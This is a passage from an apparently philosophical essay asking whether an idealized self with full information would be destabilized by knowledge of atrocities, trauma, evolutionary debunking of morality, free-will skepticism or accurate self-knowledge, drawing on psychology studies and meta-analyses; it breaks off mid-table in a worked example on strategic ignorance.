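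In a second experiment with 239 moderators, repetition no longer made false headlines more believable to participants who judged accuracy the first time they saw them. But a general warning may not be enough. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found that telling people some claims might be false made no significant difference, while cues about which claims were false did.

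An idealized self with full information would know everything that propagandists have ever said, and also which of their claims were false. Cues of that kind made the difference in the meta-analysis. However, these experiments used headlines, so they do not show how watching murders affects a person's beliefs.

Repetition can also dull moral reactions. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which people judged a misdeed less harshly after reading the same description of it several times. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) tested this in daily life. For 15 days, the researchers texted 607 Americans headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Participants later rated how unethical the misdeeds were on a 100-point scale, giving repeated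 ones 79.40 and new ones 80.85. The researchers' explanation is that repetition makes people less angry, and so less severe in their judgments.

The difference of 1.45 points is tiny, and the headlines were invented stories about companies. But the participants had learned nothing that excused the companies. An idealized self that went over every atrocity repeatedly, as Brandt's procedure would require, might also become less horrified through repetition alone.

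### Shattered assumptions

In 1992, the psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman proposed that a traumatic event can break the basic assumptions people use to interpret events and deal with others. As *Shattered Safety?* explains it, the three assumptions are that the world is benevolent, that events in it are meaningful and just, and that they themselves are worthy. When an event contradicts these assumptions so strongly that they break, the person is left distressed and distrustful.

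On this theory, a horror does damage partly because it is evidence against what a person believes. Some of the beliefs it destroys were false, such as the belief that good things happen to good people, and an idealized self could not keep them. But a person can overcorrect by replacing "people can be trusted" with "nobody can be trusted," which is also false. A content moderator might easily make this mistake, because users and software send her the worst of what people post. An idealized self with full information would also know about every rescue and every ordinary kindness, so it would have less reason to conclude that people are monsters.

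Researchers usually test the theory with the World Assumption Scale, a 32-item questionnaire meant to measure eight assumptions. *Structural Validity of the World Assumption Scale* (van Bruggen, ten Klooster and colleagues, 2018) found that the answers of 1,791 trauma patients fell into the eight expected groups, though critics have doubted that the scale measures eight assumptions. *World assumptions and their role when facing trauma in urban Sierra Leone* cites studies from several countries that report lasting changes in people's assumptions after trauma. The closest evidence on secondhand knowledge is Andreatta's conference paper *Shattered assumptions in trauma assistants*, which reported changed views of the self and the world among 131 crisis workers and paramedics.

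A survey taken after an event cannot show what people believed before it. People who already saw the world as hostile may be more likely to develop symptoms, and Gauthier and colleagues cite research in which negative thinking predicts later PTSD. *Psychological Distress Among Domestic Burglary Victims* adds that most studies applying the theory to crime victims did not test all its premises. In *Evil is Real and Attitude is Everything*, 58 wrongly convicted people described positive as well as negative changes in their view of the world.

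### Does suffering make people wiser?

Some psychologists call positive changes like these post-traumatic growth, meaning improvement that comes from struggling with a crisis. *Perceived posttraumatic growth after interpersonal trauma and subsequent well-being* lists five areas in which people report it: new opportunities, closer relationships, a sense of strength, greater appreciation of life and deeper spirituality. If horrors regularly had this effect, a defender of extrapolation could welcome them as part of the idealized self's education.

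Most of the evidence on growth after trauma comes from asking people afterward how much they have grown. Frazier and colleagues (2009), in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, instead measured students twice, two months apart, and focused on the 122 who reported a traumatic event in between. The growth these students reported was mostly unrelated to the change in their scores. Students who reported more growth had become more distressed, while those whose scores had improved had become less distressed.

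*Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* (Boals, Bedford and Callahan, 2019) repeated the test with 64 students and again found no significant link between the standard growth questionnaire and measured change. But when the students rated how they had been at the start of the semester, the change implied by those ratings did match their questionnaire scores. People may therefore notice that they have changed, but answer wrongly when asked on a questionnaire how a trauma improved them. *Retrospective and prospective measures of post-traumatic growth reflect different processes* measured stem-cell transplant patients repeatedly over five months, and the results pointed to decline.

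The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 122 longitudinal studies by Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018). Self-esteem, relationships and sense of mastery tended to improve after major life events, about as much after good events as after bad ones. Meaning and spirituality did not improve. In most studies with a control group, people who had not gone through the event changed just as much.

None of these studies measured whether people became better judges of what to want, but they do give a reason not to rely on an idealized self's own report that it has. After learning about every atrocity, it might sincerely report that the knowledge had made it wiser, much as the convert to egoism approves of the novel. Frazier and colleagues could check their students' reports against earlier scores, but we have no agreed test of wisdom about values to give before and after an extrapolation.

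### Could the idealization remove the vulnerability?

A defender of extrapolation can reply that trauma is a flaw in human memory and emotion. Gauthier and colleagues describe an account of PTSD in which fear becomes attached to cues present during the event, and those cues later set off intrusive memories, panic and avoidance. A veteran who panics at the smell of diesel learns nothing about danger from it. We could remove the panic from his idealized self and leave his knowledge of the war intact. Lin and colleagues' second experiment offers some support for this reply, because a change in how moderators approached the headlines removed a bias without hiding any headlines from them.

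This seems right about panic, nightmares and avoidance, but it is a less convincing reason to remove the capacity for horror itself. Norlin describes Rosati's example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her idealized self must be able to empathize with the friends to grasp how this makes them feel. If understanding a massacre vividly also involves feeling some of what the victims felt, a self that cannot feel horror does not fully understand the massacre. Such a self would be like Denny before he imagined the lives he could save. The theorist asked for vividness so that facts like these would move the idealized self, and removing its capacity for horror would prevent that.

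One could object that people remember pain accurately without feeling it again, so perhaps the idealized self could feel the horror once, recover, and only then decide what it wants. But a man can calmly describe how bad his toothache was because he once had it, so the idealized self would still need to be capable of horror. Recovery might also bring the dulling that Pillai and colleagues measured, and it would then be hard to tell whether the calmer judgment was better or just further from the facts.

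Removing horror could also remove some of the values the procedure is supposed to extrapolate. A father who loves his children is horrified to learn how other people's children died, partly because he knows what it would be like to lose his own. To let him study those deaths without distress, we might have to weaken that love too. Gauthier and colleagues' finding that empathy did not predict symptoms gives some hope that a person can care deeply without being easily traumatized, but a questionnaire about empathy measures much less than a father's love involves.

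### Can distress be the correct response?

If someone watched a film of a massacre and felt nothing, we would think she had missed something, even if she could answer every question about it. Horror seems to fit an atrocity the way fear fits a real danger. On this view, an idealized self that felt no distress would be making a mistake.

However, not every dark reaction is correct. Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Ethics for the Depressed*, argues that whether the state of the world can justify hopelessness depends on what a person hopes for. Severe inequality may block someone's hope of becoming rich, but it need not stop her from accepting herself. Similarly, a massacre warrants horror, but it does not show that friendship or music is worthless.

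Even justified distress can temporarily impair a person's judgment. A mother who has just learned of her son's death is right to grieve, but she should not sell her house that afternoon. Someone with full information might never reach a calmer time to decide, because if one murder warrants a day of grief, a million warrant more than 2,700 years. A theorist could limit how much the idealized self should feel, but Carlsmith asks why a "cool hour" should count for more than a hot one, and he doubts that the facts can settle the question.

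We could call distress damaging only when it affects matters unrelated to its cause, but it isn't always clear which matters are unrelated. The case is clear if a woman learns about a famine and then stops enjoying her friends' company. Suppose instead that she gives up a promising career as a violinist to work in famine relief. She might be traumatized, or she might have understood for the first time what a famine is. Nightmares would not settle the question, since she could have them either way. To decide whether the famine had anything to do with her music, we would need a view of how much she should care about each.

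## Do debunking facts about morality, free will or the self weaken motivation?

A famine gives people a reason to be distressed, but a debunking fact may change how much a person cares without being bad news for anyone. Suppose the woman who has given her life to a cause works in famine relief, and then learns how evolution and upbringing produced the sentiment behind it. The discovery could remove her justification for thinking that she ought to help strangers, if it showed that she would have thought so whether or not it was true. It could show that something she valued, such as moral duty, does not exist. Or it could weaken her motivation without doing either. For example, she might read that a certain hormone rises in people who comfort a crying child, and then lose the motivation to comfort one, even though nothing she read suggested that the child's distress was unreal or unimportant.

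An idealized self that simply lost its motivation would have malfunctioned. But giving up a value because of a sound argument might be an improvement, so we need to know which debunking arguments are sound and how much they debunk.

### Does evolution remove the justification for our values?

People almost everywhere think they have reason to do what keeps them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that natural selection explains much of this agreement. If people had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's infants, and women might not hold it against them. Street claims that selection shaped inherited tendencies more basic than opinions, such as the pull a bird may feel toward feeding its young.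 These tendencies then influenced the judgments people made once they could reflect.

Street then asks how this history is related to the truth about value. The question is a problem for realists, who think that at least some truths about value hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. A realist who says that there is no relation has to accept that following evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. Our value judgments could be right only by luck, so most of them are probably wrong. The realist can reply that people have also reflected on their values and can correct them. Street answers that we can test value judgments only against other value judgments, so if evolution has contaminated all of them, it has also contaminated the ones we use to test the rest.

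The realist could say instead that selection favored ancestors who could detect truths about value. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who felt they had a reason to protect their children left more descendants because they protected them. Adding that the feeling was correct explains nothing further. Street concludes that we should reject realism, not that nothing is valuable.

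The philosopher Richard Joyce reached a more skeptical conclusion about morality in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). Suppose you believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, and then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that causes this belief. You should stop relying on the belief until you find independent evidence. Joyce thinks evolution worked like the pill. Moral beliefs helped our ancestors cooperate, and we can explain why people have them without assuming that any are true. They might still be true, but we have no justification for them unless we find one elsewhere.

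Realists have several replies. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the claim that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that the realist is safe whether or not pain is usually bad. If it is, selection gave animals partly correct values by making them avoid pain, even though no animal ever detected badness. If it isn't, human values really are badly mistaken, and the realist can accept the skeptical result. Either way, Skarsaune says, evolution adds nothing to the worries realists already had. Critics object that this defends our value judgments by starting from one of them. But Street says that all reflection on values has to start from some value judgments, so it is hard to see what else a realist could do.

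*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard course handout, gives another common reply. If the argument refuted realism about reasons for action, it would also refute realism about reasons for belief, and few people are willing to say that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes.

Street's argument threatens some theories of idealization much more than others. If the idealized self's wants are evidence of a separate good, evolution may have distorted that evidence from the start, and more reflection would not correct it. This problem doesn't arise on theories where those wants are what makes things good, because there is no separate good they could fail to match. In one of Street's own examples of an antirealist theory, a person's reasons depend on what she would judge after bringing all her judgments into balance with one another, which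 is close to extrapolation. The woman in famine relief could accept everything Street says and have no reason to stop caring about hungry people.

The argument also wouldn't give her a reason to become selfish. The judgment that one's own survival is worth protecting is the first on Street's list of judgments that natural selection explains. If she gave up famine relief because evolution had produced her sympathy, then by the same reasoning she would have to stop looking after herself.

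### What if the thing a person values does not exist?

A machine might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, using a model of the world in which temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If it switched to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it could no longer tell which states satisfied its goal. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. It occurs when an agent defines its goal in terms of one ontology (its model of what the world contains) and then adopts a better one in which the goal may no longer be well defined.

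De Blanc suggests repairing the goal by matching each state in the new model with the states in the old model that behave most like it, then scoring the new state by the old goal. In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at an end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A program searched for the translation that let each model best predict what would happen in the other. The best result matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

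Most people would expect this answer, but the example is easy because both corridors have a right-hand end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same translation would imply that the fourth of the five satisfies the goal completely and the third about half satisfies it. That seems reasonable, though the original goal didn't require it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and adds that humans face such crises too.

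Yudkowsky's remedy for people, given in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, is that if X turns out to be made of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. For example, a species that values warmth for its own sake might discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could despair, believing that a universe made of particles contains no real warmth, or they could conclude that warmth has always consisted of moving particles and go on valuing it. The default favors the second response. On this view, someone who says "there is really no such thing as heat" is implicitly judging that only something basic to physics could be worth caring about, and the discovery about particles does not support that value judgment.

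The rule covers intuitions and feelings, but we do not always have to rescue the theories people build on them. Physicists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who came to believe that this fluid made warmth good would not need to find the closest thing to caloric. He could return to his original fondness for warmth and attach it to what heat really is. Similarly, a woman who thought "good" meant "commanded by God" and then lost her faith would not have to look for another commander. She could return to the concerns that had made the theory attractive to her.

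Going back can also remove too much. Arbital points out that Christian theology helped produce opposition to slavery. A procedure that discarded every moral belief with a factual mistake in its history might discard the belief that everyone has rights. Arbital leaves open whether an extrapolation should keep people's explicit moral theories wherever it can, keep only the well-reasoned ones, or start again from their intuitions.

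### When is a rescue only a rationalization?

Moving particles melt ice and warm a room, so someone who valued heat for these effects loses nothing by learning that heat is moving particles. A woman who treasures her husband's letters from a war does lose something if she learns that he died a year ago and that a kind friend has been writing them. The friend's letters are the closest real thing to letters from her husband, but she would be fooling herself if she transferred her feelings to them for that reason, because she treasured the letters for coming from him.

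Arbital's check is to ask what the person would have valued if she had always known the truth and nobody had suggested that it was upsetting. This works for warmth, since children who learned physics early would presumably still enjoy a fire. It works less well for the letters. If she had always known the friend wrote them, she might have come to love them as the friend's letters, but that doesn't show they can replace what she thought she had. A better check might be to ask whether she would have accepted the substitute as the same thing before the discovery, and she would not have accepted letters from a friend.

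Free will is harder because the concept has several parts. If past events and the laws of nature settle everything people do, people can still deliberate, act for their own reasons and resist threats. Compatibilist philosophers think this is all the freedom we need. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that more of the public share this view than philosophers and psychologists had assumed. A mother who is proud that her daughter worked hard can keep her pride, since the daughter did work hard. But a judge who wants criminals to suffer because they are the ultimate source of their own characters no longer has that reason. If he then found a new argument for the same sentences, we would suspect him of rationalizing.

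Moral duty can also lose some of its features in a rescue, since on Arbital's view it cannot motivate every competent reasoner. Most people can probably do without that universal force, but someone who kept promises only because she thought morality bound every possible mind might find the rescued version a poor substitute.

### Do people behave worse when they stop believing in free will?

The best-known evidence that a debunking fact weakens moral motivation comes from *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008). In the first experiment, 30 students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read that scientists now recognize free will as an illusion, and the others read about consciousness. The students then did 20 mental arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenter told them that a fault would make each answer appear unless they pressed the space bar,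 and asked them to solve the problems honestly. Those who had read the passage against free will let 14.0 answers appear on average, compared with 9.7 in the other group. But the experiment counted doing nothing as cheating, so the passage might just have made students passive.

The second experiment, with 122 students, tested active cheating. Some students spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements, such as one describing people as biological computers. They then answered 15 test questions, marked their own work, shredded it and took a dollar for each correct answer. The students who had read statements in favor of determinism took more money on average than those in the other four conditions, some of whom had no chance to cheat. Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each group of two to five students took, so one or two people may have done most of the cheating. The published paper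 reported an overall difference among the conditions (p below .01). In Vohs and Schooler's corrected copy, p is .068, above the usual .05 threshold, although the determinism condition still differs from the other four combined (p = .01).

Much larger studies have not found the effect. Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the first experiment with 621 people. They gave some participants an easier text and a more reliable questionnaire to test whether an earlier replication had failed because of its materials. These changes made no difference. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, ran five online studies. Three of them measured cheating by how many of 15 answers people claimed to have gotten right.

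| Study | Participants | Belief in free will after the skeptical text | Cheating (skeptical text vs. control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohs and Schooler, first experiment | 30 | Much weaker | 14.0 vs. 9.7 answers revealed |
| Buttrick and colleagues | 621 | No clear change | No clear difference |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Study 2 | 283 | No clear change | 9.5 vs. 10.3 answers claimed |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Study 3 | 268 | No clear change | 9.8 vs. 10.1 answers claimed |
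| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Study 5 | 982 | Slightly weaker | 9.9 vs. 10.1 answers claimed |

Study 5 is the most informative because the statements did change people's beliefs. Agreement with "I have free will" was about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale, but people did not claim more correct answers.

Genschow, Schooler and colleagues combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Skeptical messages weakened belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations. They also seemed to increase antisocial behavior by 0.33 standard deviations, but the large effects came from small studies, and larger studies tended to show no effect. This pattern often appears when researchers publish only their positive results, and correcting for it reduced the effect to zero. In eight experiments on cheating, the average increase was 0.39 (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.91), which is weak evidence that skeptical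 messages increase cheating but doesn't rule it out.

Other experiments looked at something closer to destabilization. Seto and Hicks (2016), in *Disassociating the Agent From the Self*, reported that weakening people's belief in free will made them feel they knew their true selves less well. This was one of many such findings from before the meta-analysis by Genschow and colleagues. In their combined analysis of 49 experiments on behavior, attitudes and thinking, most of the evidence for any effect disappeared once they left out the strongest result.

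None of these studies turned a believer in free will into a convinced skeptic. Their effects on belief were smaller when researchers measured them after another task, whereas an idealized self would know the truth about free will for certain and never forget it. Research on people's settled opinions is more relevant. Nadelhoffer and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Damien Crone and Neil Levy, which found no association between how strongly people ordinarily believe in free will and how morally they behave.

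### What about belief in moral facts or in a self?

In 2013, the psychologists Liane Young and A. J. Durwin had a street canvasser collect for a charity that helps poor children. Before requesting a donation, the canvasser asked some passersby a realist question, whether they agreed that some things are just right or wrong wherever you come from. Others heard an antirealist question, which suggested that morals come from culture and that moral questions have no absolute answers, and a control group heard neither. People who heard the realist question were about twice as likely to give as those in either other group. In an online experiment, people who got the realist question also said they would donate more than people who got the antirealist one.

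If the result is reliable, a reminder of moral facts can encourage generosity. If doubts about moral facts weakened motivation, we would expect the antirealist question to reduce giving below the level in the control group, but it did not seem to. A single question on the street also hardly changes anyone's beliefs, and the free will experiments are a reason to wait for large replications.

Belief in a lasting self is a better test case, because some people have studied arguments against it for years. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that personal identity is not what matters in survival. He wrote that he found this conclusion liberating and that it made him less concerned about his own death. Buddhist teachers have long said that the doctrine that there is no self has similar effects. Shaun Nichols and colleagues tested this idea in *Death and the Self* (2018) by surveying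 monastic Tibetans, lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus and Westerners. They predicted that people who denied the self would fear death less and be more generous.

They found the opposite. Of all the groups, the monastics most strongly denied that the self continues over time, but they also feared death the most. They were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. This suggests that people can sincerely accept a debunking claim while staying emotionally attached to what it denies. It does not show that the doctrine made the monastics fearful or selfish, since they differ from other people in many ways.

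The researchers noted that none of the participants were long-term meditators, who might have absorbed the doctrine more deeply. The monastics were still attached to their own lives after years of study, but we do not know whether they would be if they had the vivid understanding that many theorists require of an idealized self.

### Should people keep an illusion or a fiction?

The philosopher Saul Smilansky argues in *Free Will and Illusion* (2000) that nobody is the ultimate source of their own choices, and that it is mostly good that people believe otherwise. He fears that without this illusion they would object less strongly to punishing the innocent, take less pride in their achievements and find it harder to feel remorse. They might also excuse themselves in advance. For example, a man tempted to betray a friend would know he could later say truthfully that he had no alternative. Smilansky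 thinks most people already have the illusion, so he does not propose that anyone create it.

Other skeptics about free will, such as Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, expect people to become less vengeful when they stop believing in it. The experiments give neither side much support, because Genschow and colleagues found no reliable effect on punishment either. Smilansky could fairly reply that he was writing about a society that had fully accepted the truth, and nobody has observed such a society.

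J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people who make moral judgments claim to describe objective values, and that no such values exist. Philosophers have a related dispute about whether people should stop making moral judgments if he was right. Joyce recommends that they keep moral talk as a fiction. Someone who wants to be fit may tell himself he must do fifty sit-ups, though he knows forty-nine would do almost as much good, because thinking he must keeps him from bargaining with himself. Joyce thinks the thought "stealing is wrong" can similarly help people resist short-sighted temptation, even if they would deny it in a philosophy seminar. Abolitionists such as Ian Hinckfuss and Richard Garner reply that moral talk makes conflicts harder to settle, because each side comes to see the other as evil. Jonas Olson thinks people should go on having real moral beliefs in daily life and set them aside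 only when they do philosophy.

Joyce's proposal is weak because a person can stop pretending at any time, and is most likely to do so when temptation is strong. Olson's proposal avoids this problem, but it requires people to believe in everyday life what they reject when discussing philosophy. An idealized self with full information could not follow Olson's proposal or keep Smilansky's illusion, because it would always know the truth. It could still use Joyce's fiction, but only if it wanted something the fiction would help it get. We judge whether illusions and fictions are useful by the values people still have, so neither would help someone who had stopped valuing anything.

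### Would a collapse reveal what a person values?

In "The Absurd" (1971), Thomas Nagel considers the complaint that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He replies that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now won't matter then. More generally, if nothing matters, then that doesn't matter either, so nobody has a reason to despair about it, and Nagel recommends responding with irony instead.

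This is a good reply to someone who thinks that despair follows from the argument, but it gives the woman in famine relief no reason to get up. An argument that Jacob Ross developed in 2006 does. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that nothing matters. If something does matter, going to work is worth 10 and staying in bed is worth 0. If nothing matters, both are worth 0. Going to work then has an expected value of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so she should go. One could object that if nothing matters, acts have no value at all, which is different from having a value of zero. The argument also requires some doubt that nothing matters, which an idealized self with full information might not have.

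Neither argument would help if she understood both and still felt nothing. Whether her loss of interest reveals something about her values depends on why she cared before. If she worked in famine relief only because she thought God had commanded it, and she stops when she loses her faith, we learn that she mainly valued obedience. If she did it because hungry people suffer, nothing she has learned about evolution changes the fact that they do, so the fault is probably in her. Her enjoyment of food and music never depended on a theory of morality, so losing that too would be further evidence of a fault and would suggest that she is depressed. Whether depressed people see some things more accurately is a separate question. If she wishes she still cared, at least one of her values has survived.

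The hardest case is a woman whose idealized self stops valuing anything and has no regrets. If that self's wants determine what is good for the actual woman, nothing is good for her, even though she still loves her work and her friends. Arbital grants that consistency cannot settle the matter. After learning that heat is the motion of particles, a mind that stops loving warmth is as coherent as one that keeps loving it as particle motion, and neither could persuade the other. Arbital therefore argues for keeping such values by asking people who are still confused whether it would be sensible to end up valuing nothing. Most would say no, but they would be answering without the knowledge that was supposed to make them better judges.

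## Does an accurate view of oneself undermine motivation and well-being?

The woman in famine relief might also be discouraged by truths unrelated to evolution or free will. She could learn that she is a mediocre organizer, that her colleagues find her tiring, and that most of her projects would have gone just as well without her. An idealized self with full information would know all such facts. Some psychologists think that people have to be slightly wrong about themselves to stay happy and keep working, and that people who see themselves accurately tend to be depressed. If these psychologists are right, complete self-knowledge would be destabilizing information for nearly everyone.

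To judge this claim, we have to distinguish between people feeling good, functioning well (working hard and getting along with others, for example) and being right about themselves. A man who wrongly thinks he is a brilliant singer may be happy even though nobody will hire him.

### Are depressed people more accurate?

In 1979, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published four experiments with students, some of whom were mildly depressed. In each round, a student chose whether to press a button, and a green light then came on or stayed off. Afterward, the students estimated their control over the light. The correct answer is the difference between how often the light comes on after a press and how often it comes on without one. If it comes on 75 percent of the time either way, the student has no control, even though pressing the button usually seems to work.

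The depressed students' estimates were close to correct in all four experiments. When the light came on often or won them money, the other students thought they had control over it even when they had none. They underestimated their control when they had some but kept losing money. Psychologists call this pattern depressive realism.

*Illusions of causality* suggests that the depressed students were simply more passive, and may not have been thinking more clearly. Suppose the light comes on 75 percent of the time whatever the student does. A student who presses the button in 36 of 40 rounds sees the light follow a press 27 times, and has only four rounds to see what happens without one. A student who presses in 20 rounds sees the light come on 15 times after a press and 15 times without one, so the lack of control is much easier to notice.

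In 2012, Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies of depressive realism with 7,305 participants. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen depressed person would have a less rosy view than a randomly chosen nondepressed person only about 52 percent of the time. Both groups were too positive on average, depressed people by 0.14 standard deviations and the others by 0.29. The effect was larger in studies without an objective standard of accuracy (0.15) than in studies with one (0.03). This counts against the theory, because we can't tell realism from pessimism without such a standard.

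Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the light task with 246 online workers and 134 students. One group had no control over a light that came on in a quarter of the rounds, another had no control over a light that came on in three quarters of them, and a third had some control. The third group is useful because someone who always gives low estimates will look accurate whenever the right answer is zero. They found no sign of depressive realism. Depression made little difference among the students. Online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control, although Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* reports that anxiety may explain this. Depression was also unrelated to how far participants overestimated their scores on an intelligence test.

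According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, one of the two original researchers objected that Dev and colleagues had repeated only the second of the four experiments, which had the least robust results. She added that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions, and that it is wrong to say depressed people see the world more accurately in general. Some later experiments have found the effect. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, people with few depressive symptoms rated their control at 14.90 on average and people with more symptoms rated it at 1.16, when the correct answer was zero. But the difference was only just statistically significant (p = .047).

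The newest and largest meta-analysis, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), found a small effect in the opposite direction. Across 151 samples with 33,043 people, depressed people were less accurate by 0.09 standard deviations. Depressive realism was more likely in complex tasks, tasks about oneself and judgments of control. Distortion was more likely in severe clinical depression, in simple tasks and when people had to interpret ambiguous social information. Studies that did not mention depressive realism found distortion more often, which may be because researchers who expect realism tend to find it, or just because they choose tasks where it occurs.

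So depressed people are not generally more accurate, and the differences in either direction are tiny. Even a large difference would not show that accuracy makes people depressed, because a bad mood could instead make people more accurate. *Illusion and Well-Being* (Taylor and Brown, 1988) cites experiments in which people judged their control more realistically after researchers put them in a bad mood.

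### Do happy people need illusions?

Taylor and Brown used depressive realism to support a broader theory that positive illusions are good for people. They argued that most people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about their own future. For example, most people consider themselves better drivers than others, and students in one study rated their own behavior in a group more favorably than observers did. People also think they are more likely than their peers to have a gifted child and less likely to become ill.

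Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Most people can be better than the average person if a few people are very bad, although Taylor and Brown say they can't. If nine drivers have had no accidents and a tenth has had ten, the average is one, and nine out of ten drivers are better than average. Even when too many people rate themselves highly for all of them to be right, we don't know which of them are wrong, so the happiest drivers might be the ones who really are good.

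To show that illusions are beneficial, Taylor and Brown defined mental health as happiness, caring about others and doing productive work. They left out seeing oneself accurately, which many existing definitions included. They found that people who think well of themselves and expect to succeed are happier, try harder and persist longer. They acknowledged that the evidence on happiness was mostly correlational, and that people with high self-esteem sometimes persist at tasks they can't do.

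Confidence can also be accurate because it raises a person's chance of success. Suppose the woman in famine relief has a 90 percent chance of finishing a project if she expects to succeed, but only a 50 percent chance if she thinks her chances are even. Either belief would be correct if she held it. Confidence would help her function better without being an illusion, and she could know all the facts about her abilities without knowing which belief to have.

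*Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health* (Colvin and Block, 1994) reviewed the theory's logic and evidence and concluded that the theory "remains unproven". *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* (Taylor and Brown, 1994) replied that critics had concentrated on three pages meant only to show that illusions are common, and not on the later pages about the benefits of illusions. Further studies did not settle the matter. Taylor et al. (2003) found that people who think too well of themselves have better mental health on several measures, but other researchers described such people as poorly adjusted.

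A flaw in measurement explains some of the disagreement. Suppose two women each rate their own leadership at 7 out of 10. The first woman's friends like her and rate her 8 for both leadership and happiness. The second woman's friends like her less and rate her 4 for both. Some researchers measure self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too favorably, by subtracting the friends' rating from the person's own. The first woman would score −1 and the second +3. Self-enhancement would then seem to go with unhappiness, even though only the friends' ratings differed.

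*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined 299 samples totaling 126,916 people. In three studies that used this method and had other people rate well-being, the correlation between self-enhancement and well-being was −.17. The table shows the main results without the flawed comparisons.

| Outcome | Studies | People | Link with self-enhancement |
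|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported well-being | 237 | 117,141 | .18 |
| The same, where researchers checked self-views against a benchmark | 25 | 5,589 | .20 |
| Well-being as rated by others | 29 | 4,760 | .12 |
| Later well-being, allowing for earlier well-being | 10 | 1,432 | .14 |
| Opinion of people who had just met them | 22 | 3,633 | .11 |
| Opinion of people who already knew them | 30 | 7,201 | −.04 |

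People who see themselves too favorably tend to feel somewhat better, but the correlation is only .18, which accounts for about 3 percent of the differences in well-being. The evidence that they function better is more mixed. They make a good first impression, but people who know them think no better of them than of anyone else. Those who exaggerate their competence and drive seem more competent to others but less warm.

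Most of the studies used questionnaires on traits such as narcissism, or asked people to compare themselves with their peers, without checking whether the answers were true. Replication Index objects that a correlation can arise simply because people rated both their own qualities and their own well-being. Someone who describes everything about himself favorably will exaggerate both his talents and his happiness. The ratings by others partly answer this objection. In six studies where mental health experts judged well-being, the correlation was .25, though such a person may impress experts too.

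It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from being wrong or from having a favorable view of oneself. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, compared the two explanations in five studies with 2,823 people. Most measures of adjustment depended on how favorably people saw their own abilities, regardless of how they scored on tests of those abilities. Exaggeration had some separate effects, but the results mostly counted against both the theory that accuracy is best and the theory that slight exaggeration is. Joyce He and Stéphane Côté tested five similar theories and found support for none, according to The Varsity's *Self-insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019).

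If Humberg and colleagues are right, a talented woman who knows she is talented has most of the benefits of a positive illusion. An untalented woman with the same high opinion of herself would have to give it up if she learned the truth. The people with the most flattering false beliefs would therefore have the most to lose from full information.

### How can ignorance help self-control?

Economists have described how the truth can stop people from working even if they have no illusions. This can happen to people who care less about future benefits when the time comes to make an effort than they did when they were planning. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) showed in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* that such a person may do better to stop learning about the consequences of her choices, even if learning is free. Bénabou and Tirole (1999; final version 2002) apply the idea to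 what people know about their own abilities in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*.

Suppose the woman in famine relief is planning to write a grant application. The effort would be a loss of 4 to her, and a grant would be a later gain of 10. Her chance of getting it is either 0.75 or 1, depending on how well she writes, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She gives the later benefit its full value while planning, but half its value when she sits down to write.

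If she does not know how well she writes, her average chance of winning the grant is 0.875. When she sits down to write, the grant is worth 0.5 × 0.875 × 10 = 4.375 to her. This is more than the effort of writing the application, which is 4, so she writes it. If she knows her chance is 0.75, the grant is worth only 3.75 and she quits. If she knows her chance is 1, it is worth 5 and she writes. The table shows how good each choice is by the values she had while planning.

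| | Chance is 0.75 | Chance is 1 | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
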